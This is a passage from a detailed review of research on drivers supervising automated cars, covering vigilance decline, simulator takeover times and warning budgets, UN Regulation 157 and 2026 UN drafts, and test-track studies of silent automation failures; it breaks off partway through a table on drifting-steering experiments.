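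Greenlee and colleagues made the task harder by doubling the rate of vehicles or by making it unpredictable which side of the road the next one would be on. Both changes lowered detection, which favours the resource account. But that account also predicts that detection will decline more steeply over time when the task is harder, and the differences in decline were not statistically significant. With 15 people in each version, the experiment may have been too small to detect any.

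The team regarded a loss of sensitivity during the drive as further evidence of drained resources. However, they measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′, and Klein and Feltmate cite simulations in which A′ falls merely because the observer becomes more cautious. The participants did become more cautious, as their false alarms dropped too. This may have happened because they spent the first ten minutes learning to expect fewer dangerous vehicles, which made up 10% of the vehicles in the practice drive but about 5% in the real one. This fits a third explanation, in which watchers at first overestimate how often signals occur and gradually adjust their responses to the true rate.

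Drivers on a real motorway rarely have 15 or 30 vehicles a minute to judge, so underload becomes more plausible. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, argue that partial automation on highways leaves drivers in monotonous conditions with very little to do. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their normal sleep schedules felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and drifted into sleep more often when supervising a self-driving car than when driving. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and a driver could be overloaded in foggy traffic and half asleep an hour later.

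### How much of this applies to real driving

After the second experiment, Greenlee said drivers must stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". That claim is too strong, because the simulated drives contained 48 or 96 hazards an hour. A car whose perception fails once in 10,000 hours, the illustrative figure used earlier, would present failures about 480,000 times less often than the slower version of the experiment presented hazards. No laboratory can run a watch at that rate, because nearly every participant would finish without seeing an event.

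The closest thing to a test of extremely rare targets is a game in which players searched for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Drivers likewise have few chances to learn what unusual perception failures look like.

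The tasks are artificial in other ways that could make people look worse than they are. A stopped lorry on a motorway is in view for many seconds and keeps getting bigger, while the hazards in these experiments vanished after a third of a second. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) contrasts the usual laboratory search, in which people see separate still pictures for about two seconds each, with the continuous watching that a lifeguard does. In a 2014 experiment by Szalma and colleagues, observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene and their detection did not decline. Detection did decline on Greenlee and colleagues' simulated road, which was also a moving scene, so realism alone doesn't seem to prevent the decline.

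Evidence from professionals is mixed. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

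For cars, the most direct evidence comes from a study of people using four production models, a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. According to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the vigilance decrement was larger with Level 2 automation on than in manual driving, and it varied considerably between the cars. The decrement is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of dials and simulators, but using the laboratory miss rates of 40% or 57% in a risk formula for a real car would be guesswork.

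### What keeps people watching

Breaks have reduced the vigilance decrement since the earliest experiments. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove it. In another early study that Klein and Feltmate describe, people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes had markedly smaller declines in detection and reaction speed. A car could interrupt its driver by handing back the steering for a few minutes, although these studies did not test that. A rest stop every two hours would come too late to prevent a decline like the one in the simulated car, which began within 20 minutes.

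Telling people to concentrate is easier but less reliable. Klein and Feltmate report that it had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, whereas Kosovicheva and colleagues cite the same work as a sign that it may help. The instruction did not help with the rare road hazards.

These studies offer little support for giving drivers a second task to relieve boredom. In the early study with the 30-second interruptions, everyone watched a clock for double steps and also pressed a button when a light flashed. Those who got no interruptions still became slower and missed more as the watch went on. In Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment, having more vehicles to check made detection worse. But that was more of the same work, and a conversation or a quiz might affect a sleepy driver differently.

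Another approach is to plant test events so that targets appear more often. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Many countries already require something similar in airport security, where software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags and tells screeners when they have found one.

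*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely how such tests work. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 test displays with feedback, either scattered among the 250 real ones or in a block halfway through, improved detection in the real displays, and false alarms stayed very low. Later experiments indicated that the tests helped because they made people believe the target was more common, and that they mainly improved detection of targets resembling those in the test displays.

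Both findings make the method awkward to use in cars. The scattered test displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. For a car with one real failure per 10,000 hours, even one planted event an hour would mean 10,000 tests for each real failure, and a driver might start to assume that every odd event was a test. Practice at spotting stationary lorries may also do little to help a driver notice that the car has misread a lane marking. A company could more easily run such tests on its safety drivers than on its customers. Even in breast screening, where inserting a test image is simple, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

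A test vehicle could carry a second observer, at the cost of another salary. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on paired searching as inconclusive, because one study found that it reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it didn't.

Driver-monitoring systems use cameras and other sensors to judge whether a driver is paying attention. They can detect someone looking at a phone or falling asleep, which would deal with some of the lapses in these experiments. They are less suited to a driver who is looking straight ahead and expects nothing to happen. Studies that Becker and colleagues cite used eye trackers to show people which parts of a picture they hadn't yet looked at, but this didn't make their searches more thorough or reduce the low-prevalence effect. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall, but people still missed rare targets more often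 than common ones.

Even distraction, the easier problem, can be hard to recognise automatically. The preface that reports the four-car study also describes a test of four algorithms that used drivers' glances and data such as speed and steering. The algorithms identified the driver's state correctly about half the time when there was no distraction, and the accuracy of one fell to 30% when distraction was high.

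## Simulator experiments on takeover requests

A fallback-ready user in a Level 3 car may read or watch a film but must resume driving within seconds of a takeover request. Researchers have tested this ability mostly in driving simulators.

### The standard experiment

Many of these experiments resemble the one in *"Take over!"* (2013) by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. A simulated car drives itself at 120 km/h while the person behind the wheel does something else. The car issues a takeover request 5 or 7 seconds before it would hit an obstacle in its lane. At that speed, the obstacle is then 167 or 233 metres away.

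According to the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers in Gold's experiment took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds, and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. They used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds to respond more slowly and the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre. The review also gives time budgets and takeover times for later experiments by Dogan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. The average buffer in each is the budget minus the takeover time.

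| Experiment | Speed | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Dogan and colleagues, 2021 | 110 km/h | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| | | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
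| | | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers take over faster when they have less warning, so a short takeover time isn't necessarily a good sign. An engineer who aimed to minimise takeover time would choose the shortest warning, which is also the most likely to make drivers overreact.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, pools the most results. It covers 520 takeover cases, whose mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers' times must have varied even more, because the extremes are averages.

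Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments that recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds of warning before they must take over. In eight of them, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the range partly reflects which times the researchers chose to test. Wan and Wu tested times from 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10. Experiments most often use 7 seconds, although Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds understood the situation poorly.

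### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times skew to the right, with a few drivers taking much longer than average. In an invented example, takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.8 seconds in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate. The times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for response times because it has a long tail of slow responses. Half of the drivers take over within 2.4 seconds, but one in 20 needs more than 5.5 seconds and one in 100 needs more than 7.9 seconds.

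In a 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. If drivers need that long for the manoeuvre after taking over, a designer who simply adds 4 seconds to the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds gets a budget of 6.7 seconds.

| Time budget | Drivers left with less than 4 seconds for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| 6.7 s (average takeover time plus 4 s) | 40% |
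| 8 s | 15% |
| 10 s | 3.6% |
| 12 s | 0.9% |
| 15 s | 0.15% |

A time budget that suits the average driver leaves 40% of drivers short of time, though not all of them would crash, since many could brake harder. A designer who allowed for variation but assumed a symmetrical bell curve would also underestimate the time slow drivers need, putting the cutoff for the slowest 1% at 6.2 seconds instead of 7.9.

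Drivers who never respond don't appear in a distribution of takeover times at all, and a longer budget may do nothing for them.

### How much time the manoeuvre needs

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology to find the best buffer. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each person did nine takeovers, one for every combination of three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task in which they tracked the position of a blue box. The request, three beeps and a message on the windscreen, always came 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash that blocked its lane. Participants had to pull out, overtake and pull back in. They then rated the takeover and said how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

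Nobody crashed. Takeovers went best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, when drivers braked most gently, were most satisfied and worried least about an accident. Drivers with short buffers braked harder and steered more sharply.

However, the researchers did not assign the buffers. The budget was always 7 seconds, so a driver had a 5-second buffer only after taking over within about 2 seconds. The smooth takeovers may have come from quicker or more skilful drivers, or from easier traffic, and a slow driver given the same buffer might not do as well. The experiment also can't support the paper's claim that "longer is not always better", because no buffer could exceed 7 seconds. Participants generally wanted more than 7 seconds in total. When Li and colleagues set buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds in advance, their participants preferred 4.

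### Adapting the warning to the driver

If people differ this much, a fixed warning will be too short for some and too long for others. An adaptive time budget instead adds a buffer to the takeover time predicted for each driver and situation. Liang and colleagues based their buffers on what participants said they wanted. Their system adds 6.35 seconds if it predicts a takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds if it predicts a longer one. A driver predicted to need 2 seconds would therefore get 8.35 seconds of warning, and one predicted to need 6 seconds would get 11.3.

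Because of the jump between the two buffers, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1, gets only 8.4. The paper's smooth formula for participants' preferred budget, 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, would avoid this by giving these drivers about 8.7 and 8.8 seconds.

The two-buffer rule matched participants' stated preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second time budget. The gain is modest, and a longer fixed budget would probably also have reduced the error, since participants found 7 seconds too short. Nobody has yet driven with these adaptive budgets, either in the simulator or on a road.

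The main weakness is that the car has to predict the takeover time before it makes the request. It could base the prediction on the driver's gaze, hand and foot positions, the traffic and the driver's past behaviour. Liang and colleagues' review rates gaze as a strong predictor of delay but warns that gaze-tracking cameras are sensitive to lighting. Low sun that blinds a forward camera could also degrade the gaze-tracking camera's view of the driver's eyes.

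Even a perfect prediction helps only if the car detects the problem early enough. A car approaching the end of a motorway can choose when to request a takeover, but one whose camera has just whited out can't make the request any earlier. The Delft researchers therefore limit their method to situations that aren't time-critical. A car could still use the prediction before anything goes wrong, for instance by slowing down when its driver seems absorbed in a film, so that the driver has more time to take over within the same distance.

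Another approach is to warn the driver twice. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, had 32 young drivers play Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. A voice said "attention please", then "take over please" 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later. The second warning always came 7 seconds before a hazard. Drivers were best prepared with the 5-second interval, getting their hands on the wheel quickly and understanding the situation well. They reacted faster with intervals of 5 or 7 seconds than with 3 or 9, perhaps because a short interval left too little time to look around and a long one let their attention drift back to the game.

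The extra seconds matter because drivers tend to act before they understand the traffic situation. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed at least 7 seconds of video to reconstruct the basic layout of a traffic scene, and their judgement of speeds was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Drivers typically take over in under 3 seconds, so they may change lanes well before they have a clear picture of who is in the next one. But the best two-stage warning began 12 seconds before the hazard, so the car would have to recognise the problem from at least 333 metres away at that speed.

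### Traffic, phones, age and sleep

In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, heavy traffic delayed takeovers more than a phone conversation did. Young drivers with no other task took over after an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. During a phone conversation, they took 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. In the Delft experiment, heavier traffic worsened all six measures of the takeover, including braking and perceived risk. The memory task affected three of the six and had no clear effect on how hard drivers braked or steered.

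This doesn't mean phones are harmless, because the car in these experiments always asked for help and drivers did not have to notice the problem themselves while talking. It is also easier to end a conversation than to put down a laptop or a hot drink. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, truck drivers using a tablet needed about 4.6 seconds just to get their hands and feet into position.

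In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers took over no more slowly when watching a video than when talking on the phone. Average takeover times were 1.88 to 2.42 seconds for video and 2.11 to 2.56 seconds for conversation, depending on whether the request used sound, light, vibration or some combination. The average response was always faster when a request used more than one of these signals. The gains were a few tenths of a second, though, while the standard deviations between drivers were around one second.

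The evidence on age is inconsistent. In a study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took over after 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger ones. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference. The scenario in the Körber study was urgent and the one in the Li study was not, so older drivers may take more time when they have it. Older participants in an experiment by Yin and Pan preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15 seconds. A 45-second budget is far longer than those usually tested with younger drivers.

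Sleep causes a different problem. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. Participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a simulator seat reclined to 45 degrees. Then the seat returned upright, an alarm sounded, and they had 30 seconds to press a button and drive. The researchers recorded brain activity to see how deeply each person had been sleeping.

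People who woke from light sleep took noticeably longer to take over than those who were already awake. After deeper sleep the delay was smaller and not statistically significant, but drivers made more errors while driving. Their brains showed slow waves associated with sleepiness while their hearts beat faster than usual, which Tomzig and colleagues tentatively attribute to stress. Someone who wakes in alarm may press a button promptly and still be unfit to drive, and takeover time alone would not show this.

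They conclude that a car should avoid waking people from deeper sleep, or give them enough time to recover. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. The time budgets in the simulator experiments are all far shorter, and a car probably could not predict a perception failure that far ahead.

### False and withdrawn requests

If most takeover requests are false, drivers might learn to ignore them. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes one of the more realistic tests of a false request. DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden put 49 people in a real car on a test track. The participants believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering with a joystick, hidden behind a partition. Participants read,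 answered emails or did whatever else they liked.

After several uneventful laps, some participants got a takeover request with no apparent cause, while others got one with a "sensor malfunction" message. Over the next ten minutes, those who got the unexplained request looked at the road or the car's controls about 44% of the time, up from 35% before. The explained request had much the same effect. Trust in the system fell somewhat overall, with no significant difference between the groups.

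So one false request made people more watchful, the opposite of what a designer might fear. But the danger in false alarms comes from repetition, and this experiment had only one. It also measured where people looked but did not test how they responded to a second request. The effect of repeated false requests on drivers' failure rate therefore remains unmeasured. Drivers can also mistake a genuine request for a false one if it comes before anything looks wrong, a problem that Liang and colleagues raise about very long time budgets.

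Participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. That is slow, because simulator drivers typically take under 3 seconds to make their first deliberate steering or braking input, which comes after putting their hands on the wheel. Four participants never tried to take over. The participants had never used such a car before, and DEKRA thinks they may have needed the time to work out what was happening.

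A car may also withdraw a request, for example because the glare clears after 2 seconds. By then the driver may have dropped the phone and taken hold of the wheel. The closest evidence on the effect of this comes from laboratory studies in which people prepare for a task but then have to do something else. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) explains that people in those studies were slower to return to the task they had prepared for, apparently because they had suppressed it. A withdrawn request might likewise slow the driver's response to the next one.

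Their own experiment examined interruptions, such as a phone ringing just after a request. People watched driving videos and pressed buttons to change lane or speed. A cue telling them which change to make sped up their responses by 50 milliseconds, or by 37 if they had to decide whether a string of letters was a word between the cue and the response. These effects hardly matter when a driver has several seconds to respond. Button presses also can't show whether a driver would know who was in charge after a request had ended.

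One way to reduce the problem is to issue a "monitoring request" first, which tells the driver only to watch the road in case a takeover request follows. In an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who got both requests took over faster and kept further from a collision than those who got only a takeover request. If the car recovers, it doesn't have to hand over control, and the driver can return to an activity such as reading after little more than a few seconds.

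### Ten seconds in law

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 features designed for motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the car must also suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens as soon as it issues the demand.

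The regulation's 10 seconds gives drivers more time than the 7 seconds that most simulator studies use. In the invented population above, it would leave more than 96% of drivers with at least 4 seconds for the manoeuvre. But the time budget in a simulator ends in a collision, while under the regulation the car begins to stop itself after 10 seconds. Until then, the system has to keep driving and "manage all situations including failures".

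The rule therefore relies on the car being able to drive for 10 seconds after it issues a takeover request. This is reasonable at the end of a motorway or when one of several overlapping sensors fails, but doubtful when the car can no longer identify what is in front of it. The regulation partly allows for this by letting the car start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but the driver may then get almost no warning.

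Higher speeds make the assumption more demanding. The original regulation applied up to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a running record of changes to the rule, lists an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds.

Suppose glare prevents a car travelling at 130 km/h from recognising a stopped lorry until it is 150 metres, or 4.2 seconds, away. If the car only issues a takeover request, and the driver takes over after 2.7 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car hits the lorry at about 93 km/h. If the car brakes at that rate as soon as it recognises the lorry, it stops with about 41 metres to spare. At short range the car has to act first and involve the driver afterwards, much as Bainbridge advised for plants in which a failure leaves only seconds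 to respond.

Ordinary traffic can leave even less time. According to the legal database Lexploria, the original regulation let a car travelling at 60 km/h follow 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front. If that vehicle braked hard just as the system lost track of it, a driver reading a book would have no realistic chance of reacting in time.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems in general, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, but it is not yet in force. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

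The new rules require a car that relies on a fallback user to check that the person is ready before it hands over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. One possible criterion for readiness, from working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is whether the user has looked at the areas relevant to driving, such as the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instruments. Unlike a fixed 10 seconds, such a check takes account of differences between drivers, although a glance at a mirror doesn't prove that someone has understood the traffic in it.

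The new framework also relies less on fixed numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a January 2026 draft of a parallel UN rule, the global technical regulation, set no quantitative performance requirements. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in service. Under that approach, a manufacturer would have to show that its warning time is long enough, probably with experiments like these.

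### What the simulator leaves out

Small samples reveal little about the slowest drivers. None of the 57 people in the Delft experiment crashed, but even if the sample was perfectly representative, that result is compatible with a crash rate of up to 5% of drivers, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than 1% would crash requires testing about 300 people without a crash. One proposal for guidance on the new UN regulation encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants, and says that they shouldn't test only engineers.

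The samples are also often unrepresentative. The two-stage warning experiment used people aged 19 to 26 who had driven an average of only about 206 kilometres in the previous year. They might put down a phone faster than older drivers but handle the car worse afterwards.

Participants also know that a request is coming. In Delft, each person had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. A Level 3 owner might go months between requests and years without one caused by a real perception failure. Berger and colleagues note that after practice, drivers take over faster on real roads and brake less in simulators, but an owner's first request may already be dangerous. The usual average takeover times from simulators are therefore probably too optimistic for that first request. Averages from road tests by four manufacturers were mostly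 even shorter, but those drivers were employees whose job was to watch the road.

The effect of the lack of danger on the results is less clear. A person who knows that a crash is impossible may finish a move in the game before looking up, and the two-stage experiment gave participants an incentive to keep playing, because the Tetris score counted for 40% of the total that decided who won a cash prize. On a real motorway, fear might make the same person react faster or wrench the wheel. Researchers can't ethically test this by sending a distracted volunteer towards a real stationary lorry at 120 km/h.

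## Experiments with failures that nobody announces

A team from Volvo Cars tested whether drivers supervising an automated car would step in when it ignored an obstacle and gave no warning. The volunteers approached a stationary car on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. The stationary car was inflatable so that they could hit it safely. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported how many drivers crashed. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the videos to time what each driver did in the last few seconds.

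### A stationary object behind a lead car

Participants sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 while it followed a robot-controlled car along a rural test road at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver with hidden controls sat in the back with a test leader. After 30 minutes, the Volvo came over a crest and an object came into view in the lane about 206 metres ahead, either an inflatable car or a stuffed rubbish bag. About three seconds later, the lead car blocked the view of the object. The lead car then swerved around the object, leaving the Volvo about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away from it. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

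That was enough time for a driver who was ready to act. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car would need about 32 metres to stop, so a driver could wait almost 1.5 seconds after the swerve before braking. Most drivers steered instead, and everyone who avoided the object started steering at least a second before reaching it.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. Later accounts often round this up to a third. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

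| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Free to take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported middling trust | 4 | 0 |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 |

A driver might reasonably decide that a rubbish bag isn't worth swerving for, but drivers hit the inflatable car just as often.

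All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so inattention at the critical moment doesn't explain the crashes either. All but one also visibly reacted with surprise at some point. Yet 10 of the 21 who crashed never began to steer, 7 of those 10 never put a hand on the wheel, and none of the 21 braked.

Nobody drove the same scenario manually, so the experiment can't show how many of the crashes were due to the automation. Some drivers might have hit the object in an ordinary car too, but it is hard to believe that more than a quarter would have hit it without braking.

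### Waiting for the car to act

Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training on the car's limitations, including that it might not react to objects in the lane, and the other 16 had read written instructions. The experimenters also sent reminders to anyone who looked away too much. Yet about 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts how the automation will respond.

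One explanation involves looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. In manual driving, fast looming means the driver must brake or steer. A driver who expects the car to brake may see the same growth and wait for the car to respond. At constant speed, the rate of looming is inversely proportional to the square of the time left before impact. Drivers with low trust typically started to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, and those with high trust 1.10 seconds before, when the object's image was growing about three times as fast.

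Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues that fits this account. People using adaptive cruise control had more reason to expect the car to brake than people using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for other cars. When the adaptive system silently failed to brake for the car in front, its users braked later than those with ordinary cruise control.

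The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a car has a reason to say that they trusted the automation. But an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues also cite, provides some evidence that trust contributes to collisions. Körber and colleagues changed people's trust by varying how they introduced the system, and higher trust led to more collisions.

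Expectation can't be the whole explanation, since 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) looked for warning signs in the preceding half hour, using 54 of the drivers. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to attention reminders. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A driver-monitoring system could detect these patterns, but researchers would first need to test them on other drivers, because an algorithm can easily fit the people it was built on and still fail on others.

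*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study from May 2026, also separates seeing a hazard from acting on it. It compared responses to hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road. In manual driving, most people acted before a hazard became urgent. With Level 2 automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later than in manual driving and with less time left before a collision. The automation had little clear effect on when they first looked at the hazard. The only significant difference in first glances involved a pedestrian who never stepped out, and the paper describes it as a possible false positive.

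Expectation mismatch is therefore a different problem from the vigilance decrement. A rest break or an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away may help someone who has stopped watching, but neither will warn an attentive driver that the car isn't going to act.

### Hands on the wheel

Many Level 2 cars check that the driver is holding the wheel. When Pipkorn and colleagues wrote their paper, European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and a sound as well after 30. A driver with a hand already on the wheel should be able to steer sooner, and is less likely to be typing on a phone.

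In the Swedish experiment, the rule that drivers must hold the wheel did not make them steer sooner. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, those who had to hold the wheel typically started steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, and those free to let go started 1.58 seconds before. The difference was small and could easily have been chance. The evidence on crashes is less firm than the paper's conclusion implies. With crash rates of 30% and 26%, the rule could prevent as many as 17 crashes per 100 drivers, or it could make crashes more common.

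Holding the wheel may help more when the steering fails. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a driver can feel the wheel move wrongly and counter it by reflex. They also cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers intervened more successfully if the system demanded hands on the wheel whenever they ignored a reminder to look at the road. Two experiments by Naujoks and colleagues found no difference between allowing 10 and 120 seconds of hands-off driving, but most participants kept hold of the wheel anyway, and the car issued a takeover request before each hazard.

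A wheel sensor can confirm that a driver is able to steer quickly, but it can't detect whether the driver thinks steering is necessary.

### A warning before the hazard appears

Pipkorn's other test-track experiment, described in *The automation effect* (2020), had a much better result. Seventeen people each followed a lead car into simulated roadworks three times: once while driving manually, once after about 4.5 minutes of automation and once after about 14 minutes. During the automated drives they played a game on a tablet. The car issued a takeover request 5 to 6 seconds before the lead car moved aside and revealed the cones.

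All the drivers took over, and none of them hit a cone. They drove through the roadworks about as well as they did after manual driving. After the longer automated drive, four people failed to switch the automation off at the first attempt, possibly because they had forgotten how.

The experiments differ in much more than the warning, so the contrast between the 21 crashes and these 17 crash-free drives does not show that the warning prevented crashes. Luck is unlikely to explain the contrast, since if each driver had a 28% chance of crashing, all 17 would avoid a crash only about once in 240 tries.

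| | Stationary object | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 76 | 17 |
| Driver's task | Watch the road | Play a game until the request |
| Warning | None | 5–6 seconds before the hazard came into view |
| Hazard | A surprise object, about 3 seconds away | Cones, in a less urgent situation |
| Previous encounters with the hazard | None | Up to two |
| Comparison with manual driving | No | Yes |
| Collisions | 21 | 0 |

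A driver who has already been through the roadworks knows what will come into view from behind the lead car, and that knowledge may help as much as a warning. Pipkorn acknowledges these differences and suggests repeating the stationary-object test with a takeover request. Even with the perfect score, the true collision rate could be as high as about 16%.

The timing of the request probably mattered too. In many simulator experiments, the request and the hazard arrive together, so drivers have to get ready while closing in on an obstacle. In the roadworks experiment, drivers could get ready while the lead car was still in front of them. Pipkorn suggests that some of the poor driving seen after automation in other experiments may come from having too little time to prepare, rather than from a loss of awareness.

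Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, more directly compared failures with and without an alert. Their simulator experiment used two driving scenarios and also varied how critical the situation was. Without an alert, drivers took slightly longer to take over on average. This delay was too small to matter much in practice, but drivers then braked or swerved harder and came closer to a collision, by amounts that mattered for safety. Measuring only takeover time would therefore miss most of the harm. The criticality of the situation had a larger effect than the alert, and it also changed how the alert affected drivers' behavior after they took over.

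At the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019, *Human Automation Coordination*) gave some drivers a one-off takeover request 6 seconds before a failure, others a display that continuously showed how reliable the automation was, and others neither. Both aids helped, but when there were visible clues that a failure might be coming, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the display than with the request. Such a display could help with the low sun in the opening example, which a driver can see coming. It would not reveal a failure that was not reflected in the car's estimate of its own reliability.

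### Steering that drifts off course

Unlike the stationary object, which needed one decisive action, faulty steering can develop so gradually that a driver may not be sure at first that anything is wrong. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* with 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, one of whom they excluded from the analysis.

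In each 15-second trial, a simulated car followed a bend at about 29 km/h. After several seconds, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turning, so the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Each person did 192 trials, and the severity of the drift varied between trials.

Mole and colleagues measured severity by time to lane crossing, the time until the car leaves its lane if nobody steers. The value when the failure starts is the driver's time budget, and the value when the driver takes over is the margin that remains. Without any extra task, the average margin, in seconds, was

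margin = 0.33 + 0.36 × time to lane crossing at the start of the failure

Subtracting the margin from the starting value gives the reaction time. For the four drifts that every participant met repeatedly, the formula gives these averages:

| Time to lane crossing when the failure starts | Reaction time | Margin left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
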